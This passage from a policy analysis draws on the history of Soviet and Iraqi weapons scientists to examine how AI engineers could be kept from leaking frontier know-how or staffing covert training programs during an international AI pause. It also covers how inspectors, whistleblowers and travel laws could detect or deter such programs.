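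Willingness is also a poor predictor of behavior. If a fifth of 30,000 senior weapons scientists were willing to go, that would be 6,000 people. Even if 100 had gone, which is more than the public cases support, they would be fewer than 2 percent of that group. The grants cannot explain all of the restraint either. By early 2001 the two centers had employed about 21,000 senior scientists with money from all donors, so at least 9,000 had received nothing from them, and few of those are known to have sold their skills.

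Ganguli studied a simpler program and has stronger causal evidence. In December 1992 the financier George Soros pledged $100 million to support former Soviet scientists. His foundation first offered $500 in cash, about a year's salary, to any basic scientist who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988 and met a few other conditions, such as a low income. It paid out within four months. Scientists just above the three-paper cutoff were probably much like those just below it, so Ganguli could compare the two groups and attribute later differences to the money.

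*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the published version, reports that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff, kept more of them in science, and had lasting effects. The grants went to more than 28,000 scientists and cost about $14 million in total.

The 2011 version has more detail on who left. The $500 grants kept people in science mainly outside Moscow, where they had fewer other options, but seem to have reduced emigration only in Moscow. An additional $1,000 for the top scientists' research teams also raised output, but it seems to have made emigration easier, probably because scientists who kept publishing could still get jobs abroad. A pause might have the same side effect, because an engineer who spends it doing permitted work on a large cluster keeps skills that a foreign recruiter would want.

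The scientists Ganguli studied did basic research, so her results don't directly measure the spread of weapons skills. Her estimate also applies only to those near the cutoff, who had about three papers and were not among the top Soviet scientists.

### Criticisms

The US Energy Department ran a parallel program that also paid scientists through the ISTC, and auditors found that much of its money had gone to people who posed little risk. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 projects with 6,453 participants. Of these participants, 54 percent claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received 40 percent of the payments. The participants also included 972 people born in 1970 or later, too late to have contributed much to Soviet weapons, though some of them may also be in the first group. One Russian project leader told the auditors that his institute had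 never worked on biological weapons. After the auditors passed this on to his American sponsors, the department canceled the project.

Scientists' weapons experience was hard to check because Russia refused to hand over their résumés and the department relied largely on what participants declared. An AI company would know who had worked on its training runs, but a government paying the company's staff might have to rely on what the company told it.

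The grants also helped weapons institutes survive. ISTC agreements did not stop participants from doing weapons research for their institutes on other days. In 2007, officials at 10 of 22 institutes said the Energy Department's money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Some lawmakers objected that aided institutes were also supplying expertise for Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*. A scheme to keep AI teams together during a pause would face the same trade-off.

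Some of the money never reached the scientists. The Energy Department's program had spent 63 percent of its funds in the United States, according to Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a summary of a 1999 audit.

By 2007 Russia's economy had recovered, and a senior official of its atomic energy agency told GAO that the Energy Department's program was no longer relevant. The department had already extended it to Iraq and Libya. President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree in August 2010 confirming that Russia would leave the ISTC, and the Moscow office closed in July 2015, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. The center moved to Kazakhstan, and Western governments lost a program that had let outsiders visit Russian laboratories and interview their staff. A similar scheme for AI engineers would also depend on the host government's consent, and a government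 planning to break the agreement would have good reason to withdraw that consent.

### How AI engineers differ

Frontier AI engineers are far richer than Soviet scientists were, so few would go abroad to support their families. Most could also find other work at home, because trading firms and advertising companies want many of the same skills. Some Soviet bioweapons specialists, by contrast, had skills with no civilian use. This suggests that a smaller share of AI engineers than of Soviet scientists would sell their know-how out of need.

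AI engineers' wealth also makes them much more expensive to pay. The ISTC's total project spending over 18 years would cover about two months of the $5 billion annual payroll in the earlier example. Their smaller number helps, since a government could deal individually with 10,000 engineers, which it could never do with up to 75,000 scientists whose names it mostly didn't know.

AI engineers also tend to be young. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* found that older scientists were less willing to work for hostile states. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, which uses the same survey, found that younger scientists felt less responsibility to society for their work.

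The most worrying difference is that an engineer determined to continue frontier training during a pause would have no legitimate place to do so in any participating country. A Soviet physicist who wanted to keep doing physics could move to Boston or Tel Aviv, which competed with Tehran for talent and usually won.

Russian scientists who left after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine may be a better guide to motives than those who left in the 1990s. CISRUS's *Russian Scientists in the USA* (2025) reports that every scientist interviewed said they left mainly because they feared that war would isolate Russian science and make "real science" impossible. Unlike many emigrants of the 1990s, they did not want jobs outside research. A grant that replaced a lost salary would have done little to keep these scientists in Russia. The interviews cover only people who left, so they don't show how common the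 motive was.

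## Iraqi weapons scientists under inspection and after the 2003 invasion

Western aid reached Soviet weapons scientists because their governments agreed to it, but Iraq's weapons scientists worked for a government that lied to inspectors and could punish anyone who spoke to them. It held on to these specialists for twelve years after their programs stopped. A US-led invasion then removed that government, leaving the scientists without an employer and often in danger.

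Iraq made chemical weapons in large quantities during its war with Iran in the 1980s. Its nuclear program had several thousand staff by early 1991 but had enriched only micrograms of uranium. After Iraq lost the Gulf War that year, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. The Council also kept economic sanctions in force. The IAEA inspected the nuclear sites, and a new UN commission handled the rest. The inspectors left at the end of 1998 and returned in November 2002.

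### Names, documents and defectors

Hans Blix, who led the UN's non-nuclear inspectors from 2000, reasoned that a big weapons program would need many people, so some of them could reveal it. He said earlier inspectors had learned a great deal from interviews, according to the British Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*.

Inspectors needed names to choose whom to interview, but Iraq's lists were unreliable. In January 2003 Blix complained that Iraq had named only about 400 people from its chemical, biological and missile programs, although earlier inspectors knew of more than 3,500. The longer list was unreliable too. An official from the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors later said Iraq had padded its declarations with people who had never worked on weapons, according to the *Addendums to the Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor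 to the DCI* (2005). A senior Iraqi told the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, that the true core was between 600 and 1,100 scientists, or between one in six and one in three of the names on the longer list. The group could not verify any of these numbers.

Documents and equipment were harder for Iraq to dispute. It admitted to its large enrichment program in the summer of 1991, after inspectors seized some of the machinery, and to its planned bomb factory that autumn, after they seized papers about it.

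The biggest disclosure came after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan in August 1995. The Iraqi government then handed over a large collection of documents and equipment, and admitted that in 1990 it had planned to build one bomb quickly from the fuel of its research reactors. Fear of what Kamel would say probably prompted much of this disclosure.

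Defectors' accounts varied in reliability, however. Kamel told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons in 1991. This was broadly true, but American officials later cited his defection as evidence that Iraq was still hiding weapons. Another Iraqi, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons factories that he later admitted making up.

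### Interviews with minders, and Resolution 1441

Iraqi officials usually sat in on the inspectors' interviews with scientists. Blix said most interviews had gone well, but that the officials had clearly intimidated quite a number of the scientists. A scientist whose family lived in Baghdad had every reason to repeat the government's account. The inspectors had no good way of knowing whether a scientist's denial was true, because an honest scientist would have said the same thing. The Iraq Survey Group later found no sign that Iraq had resumed nuclear weapons work after 1991, so the scientists who denied it in 2002 were telling the truth.

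Resolution 1441, which the Security Council passed in November 2002, was meant to solve this. It let inspectors interview anyone they chose in private, and take people and their families out of Iraq for the interviews. UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* reported that the UN commission had asked 13 Iraqis for private interviews but had not yet held any. Two of the Iraqis had insisted on having a witness. This made sense, because without a witness the scientists could not prove to their superiors that they had kept quiet.

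Some scientists later agreed to private interviews. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* describes sessions lasting two and a half to four hours with no Iraqi witness present. By 7 March 2003 the commission had asked 38 people, and 10 had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week, according to CNN's *Transcript of Blix's U.N. presentation* (2003). By then Iraq was encouraging scientists to attend alone. Blix still thought it difficult to rule out pressure on people interviewed inside the country, and said he would soon ask for interviews abroad.

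TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported a plan to take scientists to Cyprus. Blix had doubted that he could take anyone out of Iraq if its government objected. Gulf News' *Interviews begin with N-experts* reported that Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, wanted Washington to assure him that the scientists could get asylum or go home safely. The invasion began 13 days after Blix's briefing and ended the effort.

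The interviewers' skill was a separate problem. British officials worried that the inspectors lacked the expertise to use interviews well, and the Americans did little better once they had scientists in custody with no minders present. Many detainees had up to four interrogators in turn, who covered the same topics dozens of times. The detainees learned what their questioners wanted and settled on a common story, such as blaming everything on Kamel, who was dead. They were more open with former UN inspectors whom they had known for years and respected.

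### How Iraq held on to its nuclear staff

According to *Nuclear*, a volume of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, Kamel began distributing the program's staff among Iraqi military factories and research centers in 1992, often as whole groups. All the program's materials scientists eventually worked at one company and all its chemists at another. A former member of the program said the purpose was to keep researchers together for a future restart.

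In their new work, the chemists purified phosphoric acid and separated rare metals, using methods similar to those for extracting uranium. Other staff set up university laboratories with equipment from the enrichment plants.

The government used both money and force to keep its weapons scientists. It gave selected scientists cash grants twice a year and paid former nuclear staff more than their colleagues until 1997, when a new head of the military industry ended this. Salaries rose once Iraq could sell oil again. Scientists could not freely travel abroad or change jobs. Even so, many left the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission in 1999 because conditions were poor, according to a former scientist there, and Saddam responded by raising pay and forbidding others to leave.

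The reasons for this are less clear. The volume's summary describes the 1992 transfers as an attempt to keep the program's intellectual core, but its detailed chapter says the investigators found no clear indications of intent. Iraq also needed engineers to rebuild after the bombing. In about March 2001 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission asked Saddam to send its former scientists back, and Saddam refused because the military factories needed them. He later ordered the commission to keep its nuclear scientists together, supposedly for new projects, though nobody could describe them.

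### How much they forgot

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq's ability to restart its nuclear program had steadily decayed after 1991, despite efforts to keep the staff. Many senior people no longer did technical work. Of the 20 former program members whose later jobs the group lists, 12 were running state companies, research centers or, in one case, the Atomic Energy Commission by the late 1990s.

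Several of the old weapons specialists worked together again on a rail gun, which fires a projectile with electric current. Khalid Ibrahim Sa'id, the former head of nuclear weapons design, led the project and hoped the gun could shoot down aircraft. In his papers, he discussed speeds of up to 10,000 meters per second, but the best test reached 885 meters per second, roughly the speed of a rifle bullet. Saddam's former science adviser, Amir al-Sadi, called the idea ridiculous. He also said that younger scientists could no longer distinguish proving an idea from being able to mass-produce a weapon.

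These are weak measures of how much know-how decayed. Nobody tested what the scientists could still do, and people speaking to an occupying army had reason to play down their abilities. Bombing, inspections and sanctions had also taken away most of their equipment. A designer of Iraq's centrifuges thought a restart was impossible in the conditions of 2002, but he might have thought differently if he'd had a working factory.

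Iraq seems to have been closer to making chemical weapons than nuclear ones. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, told US senators in October 2004 that by 2003 Iraq could have made mustard agent within months and nerve agent in less than a year or two. Iraq had already made these weapons by the ton, whereas its nuclear staff had never finished a bomb. Its chemists had also kept working in ordinary industry, with much of the same kind of equipment. In an AI pause, distributed-systems engineers would probably be more like the chemists, and pre-training researchers more like the bomb designers.

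### The barrel in Obeidi's garden

Mahdi Obeidi headed Iraq's centrifuge program before 1991. In 1991 he hid a set of centrifuge drawings and key parts in a barrel in the rose garden behind his house, and in 2003 he handed them to American officials. The CIA (2003) said that IAEA inspectors had interviewed him as late as 2002 and that he had not told them about the cache. David Kay, a former inspector who was then leading the American search for Iraqi weapons, told CNN (2003) that no normal international inspection could have found the barrel.

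Obeidi said he had acted on orders. He said Kamel approved the hiding place in 1991, Saddam's son Qusay confirmed the order in 1992, and nobody contacted him about it after that. A former weapons designer was very skeptical that such an order existed, and al-Sadi said that scientists who kept nuclear material at home had acted on their own. A second scientist, from a different enrichment project, had hidden technical reports, a mass spectrometer and high-purity graphite near his home without being told to, though he thought his superiors knew.

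The White House said the find supported its claim that Iraq had hidden weapons programs. The IAEA took it as proof that Iraq had never revived its nuclear program, according to Fox News' *White House, U.N. Nuke Agency Differ on Iraq Centrifuge Find*. The two readings are compatible, since Obeidi had deceived the inspectors and the parts had sat unused for twelve years.

Obeidi's claim, reported by the CIA, that the barrel held everything needed to rebuild the program was overstated. By 1991 Iraq had run a single centrifuge on a test stand, with help from German engineers. The engineers had brought designs based on the technology of Urenco, the company whose plans Khan copied. A weapons program would have needed thousands of machines, tons of uranium gas, and people to redevelop the manufacturing. The drawings would have saved time, perhaps years, but only for a team that could still use them.

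An AI engineer could hide the code and logs of a frontier run at least as easily as centrifuge drawings, but the files would become outdated sooner if the hardware changed during the pause.

### Detention, unemployment and flight

In May 2003, two months after the invasion began, the American-led occupation authority barred senior members of Saddam's Ba'ath Party from public jobs. It also dissolved the armed forces and the Military Industrialization Commission, which employed most of the former nuclear staff. Before the war, advisers to a State Department study had urged the U.S. government to convert Iraq's arms industry to civilian work. Arms Control Today's *Cooperative Threat Reduction for Conventional Weapons Expertise* describes how that plan was dropped in the months before the invasion.

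Many of the scientists' workplaces were also gone. In the autumn of 2004, the Iraq Survey Group visited 16 sites linked to the old nuclear program and found about two-thirds of them destroyed or out of operation. The buildings of the company that had taken in the materials scientists had been destroyed.

The Americans had a list of more than 300 Iraqis they wanted to arrest, and had detained 105 of them by March 2005. Only the top 55 names were widely known. Scientists at almost every level therefore feared arrest and tried to stay out of sight, which made it harder to offer them other work. Some of the detentions turned out to be mistakes.

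Other public jobs were scarce for scientists who were free. The new government's monitoring office employed a few, but in junior positions because of the rules on Ba'ath members. Universities had sheltered nuclear staff in the 1990s, but after 2003 they became dangerous for people with ties to the old regime. Press reports claimed that insurgents had killed more than 1,000 professionals and intellectuals by March 2004, including the president of Baghdad University. The Iraq Survey Group did not vouch for the number but said it reflected widespread fear.

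Some scientists left Iraq. The Christian Science Monitor's *A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists in Iraq* quotes one observer as saying that key scientists had already gone to Syria, Sudan and elsewhere, and mentions a report that the former head of the long-range missile program had fled to Iran. By 2005 the Iraq Survey Group had seen very few reports of hostile states recruiting Iraqi specialists, and none of an Iraqi working in a foreign weapons program. It expected most emigrants to prefer Western countries, where many had studied or had relatives. But its late interviews reached only monitoring officials and detainees, according to its *Note for the Comprehensive Report With Addendums*, so it was poorly placed to notice people who had gone abroad.

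### A redirection program that reached about 140 people

The United States started to offer these scientists civilian work on 18 December 2003, nine months after the invasion. The State Department's *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts* (2003) announced a two-year program, with an office in Baghdad, to keep specialists from working for "countries of concern" and to help rebuild Iraq. The program borrowed its approach from aid to Soviet scientists. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, put the cost at up to $20 million, with $2 million to start. Scientists would first get stipends to attend training and seminars, followed by civilian projects such as a desalination plant. The Energy Department set up a smaller parallel effort, which Arms Control Today (2004) says would begin by surveying Iraq's scientific institutions.

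The State Department counted 400 to 500 relevant specialists in an August 2004 report. That October, an official said the American programs had identified and engaged the "overwhelming majority" of them, according to Kerr's *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain*. The department's later figures are much lower. It claimed about 120 scientists in January 2005, according to United Press International's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons* (2005), and a total of more than 140 since 2003 in a secret cable that later leaked, *Transition of the Iraq Scientist Engagement Program (ISEP)* (2009).

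The program reached about a third of the people on its list, and added only about 20 in the four years after January 2005. The earlier official may have counted anyone his colleagues had spoken to. If the department spent the full $20 million, that was about $140,000 per scientist, while the Moscow science center's grants to Soviet specialists averaged about $7,200. Much of the difference presumably paid for running an office in a war zone.

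### Chemical weapons for the Islamic State

By early 2005 the Iraq Survey Group knew of only one scientist from the old weapons programs who had helped terrorists or insurgents. Several other Iraqis with general chemical training had also helped them, but with poor results. The most serious case came in June 2014, when the Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, and gained control of its factories and laboratories.

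Salih al-Sabawi led the Islamic State's chemical program. US Central Command said he had worked as a chemical weapons engineer at Saddam's main production plant and had joined al-Qaeda in Iraq, its forerunner, in 2005. According to Kurdish intelligence cited in a Washington Post report, reposted online as *Alarmed by the threat, US officials launched an operation in 2015*, the group's leaders asked him whether he could produce the weapons he had made for Saddam, and he said yes. Within about six months, the group had mustard agent and chlorine-filled bombs and rockets. An American airstrike killed him in January 2015.

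Suleiman al-Afari then became one of the program's key figures. He was a geologist at Iraq's industry ministry when Mosul fell. In an account summarized by HSToday, he said that the Islamic State had become the government, that he wanted to keep getting paid, and that he ran a mustard production line for 15 months. He also found the steel tanks, pipes and valves it needed. But Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, described him in 2016 as a former specialist in chemical and biological weapons under Saddam. It is unclear from these sources whether he had weapons experience. He gave his account as a prisoner and may have wanted to seem less important.

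The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* says that the Islamic State was the first non-state group to both make a banned warfare agent and build a way to fire it. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later found that the group had fired mustard from artillery at the Syrian town of Marea on 1 September 2015, and that 11 people had symptoms, according to Arms Control Today's *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria*. But the weapons were crude. US officials thought the group's mustard was probably too weak to kill, as The Christian Science Monitor's *What is the ISIS top chemical weapons engineer telling the US* reports. Iraq's old program, by comparison, had filled tens of thousands of munitions with chemical agents.

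### Two lessons that people take from Iraq

One common lesson is that a state that keeps its specialists together keeps the option to restart its weapons program. For Iraq, the evidence is mostly the block transfers of specialists in 1992, the travel bans, and statements by senior officials that they had assumed Saddam would resume once sanctions ended. This evidence doesn't show that a restart would have worked, because Iraq never tried one. A government that only wanted its best engineers for air defense and reconstruction would also have done many of the same things.

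Iraq shows that keeping people employed is not enough to keep them capable. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the bomb designers fell well behind where they had been in 1991, although they spent the next twelve years in the same country and often in the same companies. The loss of equipment and money probably explains much of this decline. During an AI pause, a government that paid idled engineers and kept its large clusters in working order would be in a much better position to resume work than Saddam was. Inspectors could reasonably worry more about retained staff where the clusters also remained.

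The other lesson is that specialists whom a state abandons without pay or protection become a proliferation risk. The best evidence is al-Sabawi, who joined the insurgency two years after the occupation dissolved the organization that had run Iraq's chemical weapons plants. But many Iraqis joined for political or religious reasons, and nobody seems to have established that he would have stayed out if he had kept a job. Al-Afari fits the lesson badly. He had a salary until 2014 and worked for the Islamic State because it took over the city where he worked.

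Even if al-Afari had worked on Saddam's weapons, the known cases are only two or three people from a core of 600 to 1,100, at most half of 1 percent, although most of that core got nothing from the American program. Secret recruitment would raise the share, and the killings and chaos may have left some people unable to work for anybody. But the group needed only a few people to make mustard agent, which takes common chemicals and simple equipment, and it needed them only after it controlled a city. Without territory, insurgents with general chemical training had achieved very little.

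If abandonment was not the main cause, paying idled specialists would have prevented only part of what happened. It might have kept al-Sabawi at home, but al-Afari's case suggests that a team kept in place will work for whoever takes control of its employer. A government that keeps frontier engineers together through a pause would also be keeping them for its successors, including one that took power by force and had never agreed to the pause.

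## How covert AI programs would be staffed and detected through their people

A government that keeps its specialists could have some of them work in secret while the agreement is in force. Inspectors would look for the hidden data center, which needs land, power and cooling, and they could also look for its staff. How well the search for staff works depends mainly on how many people a covert program needs. A program of 2,000 people is hard to keep secret, but one of 20 might leave hardly any trace.

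### The names on the papers

Developers often credit their staff by name when they release a model, so the credits roughly indicate team size. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) lists about 280 people, Meta's Llama 3 report (2024) more than 500, and Google's Gemini 2.5 report (2025) more than 3,000. Scher and colleagues counted only 199 authors for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek lists most of them under research and engineering, and the rest under data labeling or business and compliance.

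These author lists can include too many people or too few. A company may credit people who spent a few weeks on one component, or staff whom a secret program could do without. It may also leave out people who built the cluster or wrote software that the team inherited. DeepSeek started with a working cluster, and the paper describing that cluster has 52 authors.

A covert program to repeat something like DeepSeek-V3 would probably need 100 to 300 technical people. That is 1 to 3 percent of the 10,000 idled engineers in the earlier example, so a state with its own frontier companies could recruit them all domestically. Going beyond the best existing models would take more people, because most of the work would go into experiments that fail. A few people could run small experiments on the 16 chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, but they could not test the results at scale.

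Many other people, including builders, electricians, guards and purchasing clerks, could notice that a site is odd without understanding its purpose. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) makes this point about a hidden network spread over many small sites. Technicians would have to visit every site, and the operator could never be sure that none of them would report it.

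### What AI systems can take over

AI systems that write code and run experiments reduce the number of people a program needs. Scher argues that most AI research needs both human experts and chips until AI becomes good enough at the research, after which "only compute is needed". In 2026 he judged that people still mattered, but he expected the balance to shift substantially toward compute within several years.

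By Anthropic's count, AI agents in its research groups were working about 19 hours for every human hour in August 2026. That ratio measures how heavily the company uses agents, not how many people they could replace, because people may still have to choose the experiments and check the results.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes how frontier companies increasingly use AI, often models they have not yet released, to speed up their own research. It finds no consensus on whether AI progress will accelerate or plateau as automation grows. According to the report, new data may not settle the question, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works.

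If AI systems could do 80 percent (an invented figure) of the work of a 150-person technical team, about 30 people would be left, or three in each of the ten specialties in the earlier model.

Participating states could monitor commercial models for banned research, so a covert program would have to run its own copies on hidden chips. These copies would leave fewer clues than human staff, whose relatives may notice they are missing. But Scher notes that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people.

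### Silent journals and missing colleagues

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger, and he wanted to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and saw that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

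Flyorov was right about the Americans, who had begun withholding fission papers in 1940. His letter may not have mattered much, though, because Soviet spies had already obtained a secret British report on the bomb.

It would be harder to detect a covert AI program by noticing that researchers had stopped publishing. Frontier companies were already withholding technical information well before any pause. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, for example, gave no details of the model's size, data or training method. Once a pause began, thousands of honest researchers would also stop publishing because their work had ended. Inspectors would learn more by checking whether experts had visible new jobs than by checking whether they had published new papers.

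Plan A would require the publication of even training code and experimental results, as Planned Obsolescence explains. A well-known researcher who still worked in the field but whose work appeared nowhere would therefore stand out more.

Hiring is another clue, because a covert training program needs both distributed-systems engineers and pre-training researchers. A company that only serves existing models needs the engineers but has little use for the researchers. A defense institute or power company that hired both would be worth inspecting. Recruiting also reveals the program to people who decline to join. If one engineer in four accepted a secret offer, a program that needed 50 would have to approach 200, and the 150 who declined would know that it existed.

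In 2022 Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company, used public records to identify at least 162 scientists who had worked at the Los Alamos laboratory and later did research in China. These scientists had not hidden their careers, so the finding doesn't show that inspectors could trace someone whose employer wanted to hide them.

Families and returning colleagues know things that don't appear in any record. Scher says intelligence services might interview people close to the researchers, among others. In the 1950s, Western services learned about Soviet centrifuge work by questioning German and Austrian specialists, including Zippe, as the Soviet Union let them go home. Such accounts often come years after the work they describe.

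### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Scher thinks that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. A simple model shows why the size of the program matters so much to whistleblowing. Suppose that n people know what the program is for, and that each has the same independent probability p of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one of them reports it within t years is 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t). Over five years, with invented values of p, it comes to:

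| People who know | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 200 | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |

The history of the Soviet biological weapons organization Biopreparat suggests that p can be very low. Biopreparat had 30,000 employees and operated for about 15 years before Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. Most employees probably didn't know its full purpose, but even if only 3,000 did, that is one high-level defector in about 45,000 person-years. The rate would presumably be higher in a more open country, because the Soviet Union was extremely hard to leave.

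To raise that rate, Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels and large rewards, like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A foreign government running a covert program would pay no penalty, so the coalition would need its own fund. The rewards could be large because the fund would pay only for tips that proved true. But whistleblower programs sometimes start slowly, perhaps because few people know about them or trust them, so it would help states to set one up before they needed it.

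Money does little to persuade someone who expects to go to prison for speaking out. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs and a description of its work in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Scher therefore proposes asylum that covers a whistleblower's family as well. But asylum and rewards also tempt people to invent claims. Curveball, the informant who made up Iraq's mobile weapons factories, was seeking asylum in Germany at the time.

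Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows its inspectors to do at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent abuse. That would protect an engineer from a hostile foreign inspector, but it might also put an official of the suspected government in the room, as happened in Iraq, where the officials' presence made interviews hard to interpret.

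Better lie detection would help. American intelligence agencies give their staff polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these work for screening. Scher would use them only as an extra signal that prompts further investigation, and he wants states to fund research on better methods.

Intelligence services could also monitor the finances of suspect organizations for signs of hiring or chip rentals, and pose as recruiters to catch people willing to join. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START accepted that each side would watch the other by its own technical means, but AI research has a smaller physical footprint than a missile program, and Scher expects it to be harder to detect. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but flood it with noise, making human sources more valuable. The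 CIA has an interest in that conclusion because it recruits human sources, but the argument fits the problem of detecting a small research team fairly well.

A tip is useful only if inspectors can follow it up. Scher recommends international search warrants and short-notice visits, and notes that researchers usually write down their ideas and experiments, so a search may find records. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand such visits since the treaty took effect in 1997, but none has ever done so. Scher also warns that governments could misuse these tools for surveillance and political repression, which is a serious objection to using them on thousands of people who have done nothing wrong.

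### How fast Plan A expects a covert program to move

Plan A bases its estimates on chips, not people. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. A program using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The detailed estimate, quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional Research for Plan A*, a post that lists open questions about the plan, has a wider range. It is that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence, if it started diverting chips a year before the deal. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. That is more than 700 times the number of accelerators DeepSeek used for V3, because the scenario assumes enormous growth in chip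 production by 2029. The post notes "substantial uncertainty" and differing intuitions within the team.

In a reply in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the project's team estimates that a covert program would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading laboratories had before the deal. The team gives such a program about a 10 percent chance of reaching AI as good as the best human experts, undetected, before 2040. It thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that the deal itself collapses or badly weakens by then.

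If progress were proportional to computing power, a covert program with a thirtieth of a leading laboratory's chips would need 30 years to do one year of the laboratory's work. It would be faster than that because it could read everyone else's published research, and this transparency would also reduce the number of researchers it needed. Plan A deliberately slows the discovery of new algorithms and lets lawful progress come mostly from more chips, on the reasoning that ideas spread to covert programs but chips do not.

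The reader who quoted the estimate objects that this may not be enough. By one estimate, running a human brain takes about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of one H100, so a program with 1.5 million H100s could run more than a million brains if it found an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. The reader also asks what would stop the program from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed not to use. When a commenter on the other post raised brain-like designs, the reply was that sudden breakthroughs needing little computing power have been rare, and that researchers have long looked for brain-like methods without success.

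The past is a reasonable guide here, but human researchers did the searching then. A hidden program with a million chips and AI systems capable of research might search much faster, so the 10 percent figure seems to depend heavily on how much those systems could do without new large-scale experiments.

The estimate also applies to a world in which lawful AI keeps improving. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* suggested that states destroy their chip factories instead, and put the chance that spies would then uncover a covert program at over 70 percent. AI Futures Project replied that 100,000 hidden GPUs would give little advantage under Plan A but might give a real one in a world that had stopped developing AI. Under a halt like the one in the MIRI draft, even a slow covert program could eventually pull ahead, so finding its staff would matter more.

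### Scattered staff and false alarms

To notice that an engineer is missing, inspectors need a list of engineers and a way to check it. This is easiest at the start of a pause, when a few companies employ most of the people on the list and can report who works there. If a fifth of the remaining staff left each year, about a third would still be with their original employers after five years. The rest would have moved to trading firms, startups, universities and government agencies or stopped working, and some would live where inspectors had no access.

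When engineers scatter across many employers, inspectors lose track of more of them for ordinary reasons, which creates false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that the register has 10,000 names, 50 of those people join a covert program, and inspectors lose track of 40 of the 50. If most of the others work at a few companies, inspectors might also lose track of 2 percent of them, or about 200 people, so one missing person in six would be in the program. If the others have scattered and inspectors lose track of 20 percent of them, about 2,030 people would be missing in total, and only one in 51 would be in the program. A staff able to interview 500 people a year could question everyone missing in the first case. In the second, it could question only a quarter of them in a year, including on average ten of the 40 in the program.

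Several of Scher's other measures also require people to be in known organizations. He suggests stationing auditors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since 1978. He also suggests asking at least five employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that no banned research is under way. The statements would take little effort, but he thinks they would fail against a highly competent adversary. Neither measure covers researchers who have left AI companies, for example to write trading software.

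Keeping engineers at a few companies also has a drawback for detection. A government could set up its program inside one of them, and everyone on the register would still be at a known employer. Inspectors would have to find out what people were working on, which is harder than finding out where they work. The company's managers would also know their staff well enough to approach only those likely to agree, so fewer people would learn of the program and refuse to join.

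Automation would make the search harder in either case. If AI systems cut the program's staff from 50 people to 20, and inspectors again lost track of four-fifths of those 20, only about one in 126 of the missing people on the scattered register would be in the program.

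## Laws that restrict where AI experts may work and travel

Inspectors would lose track of fewer engineers if the law limited where those engineers could go, and several governments already have such laws. China can stop its citizens from leaving, while the United States mostly lets people leave but punishes them if they give foreigners certain kinds of help. Private employers add limits through contracts. A government that joined a training pause would probably start by adapting these rules, which were written for other purposes.

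### Travel approval in China

China has for years restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. In 2026 it extended these restrictions to AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some founders, researchers and executives now need official approval before they go abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times. Agencies judge the importance of a person's work, as well as rank and employer, when deciding whom to restrict. Before the new rules, some private-sector engineers had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission.

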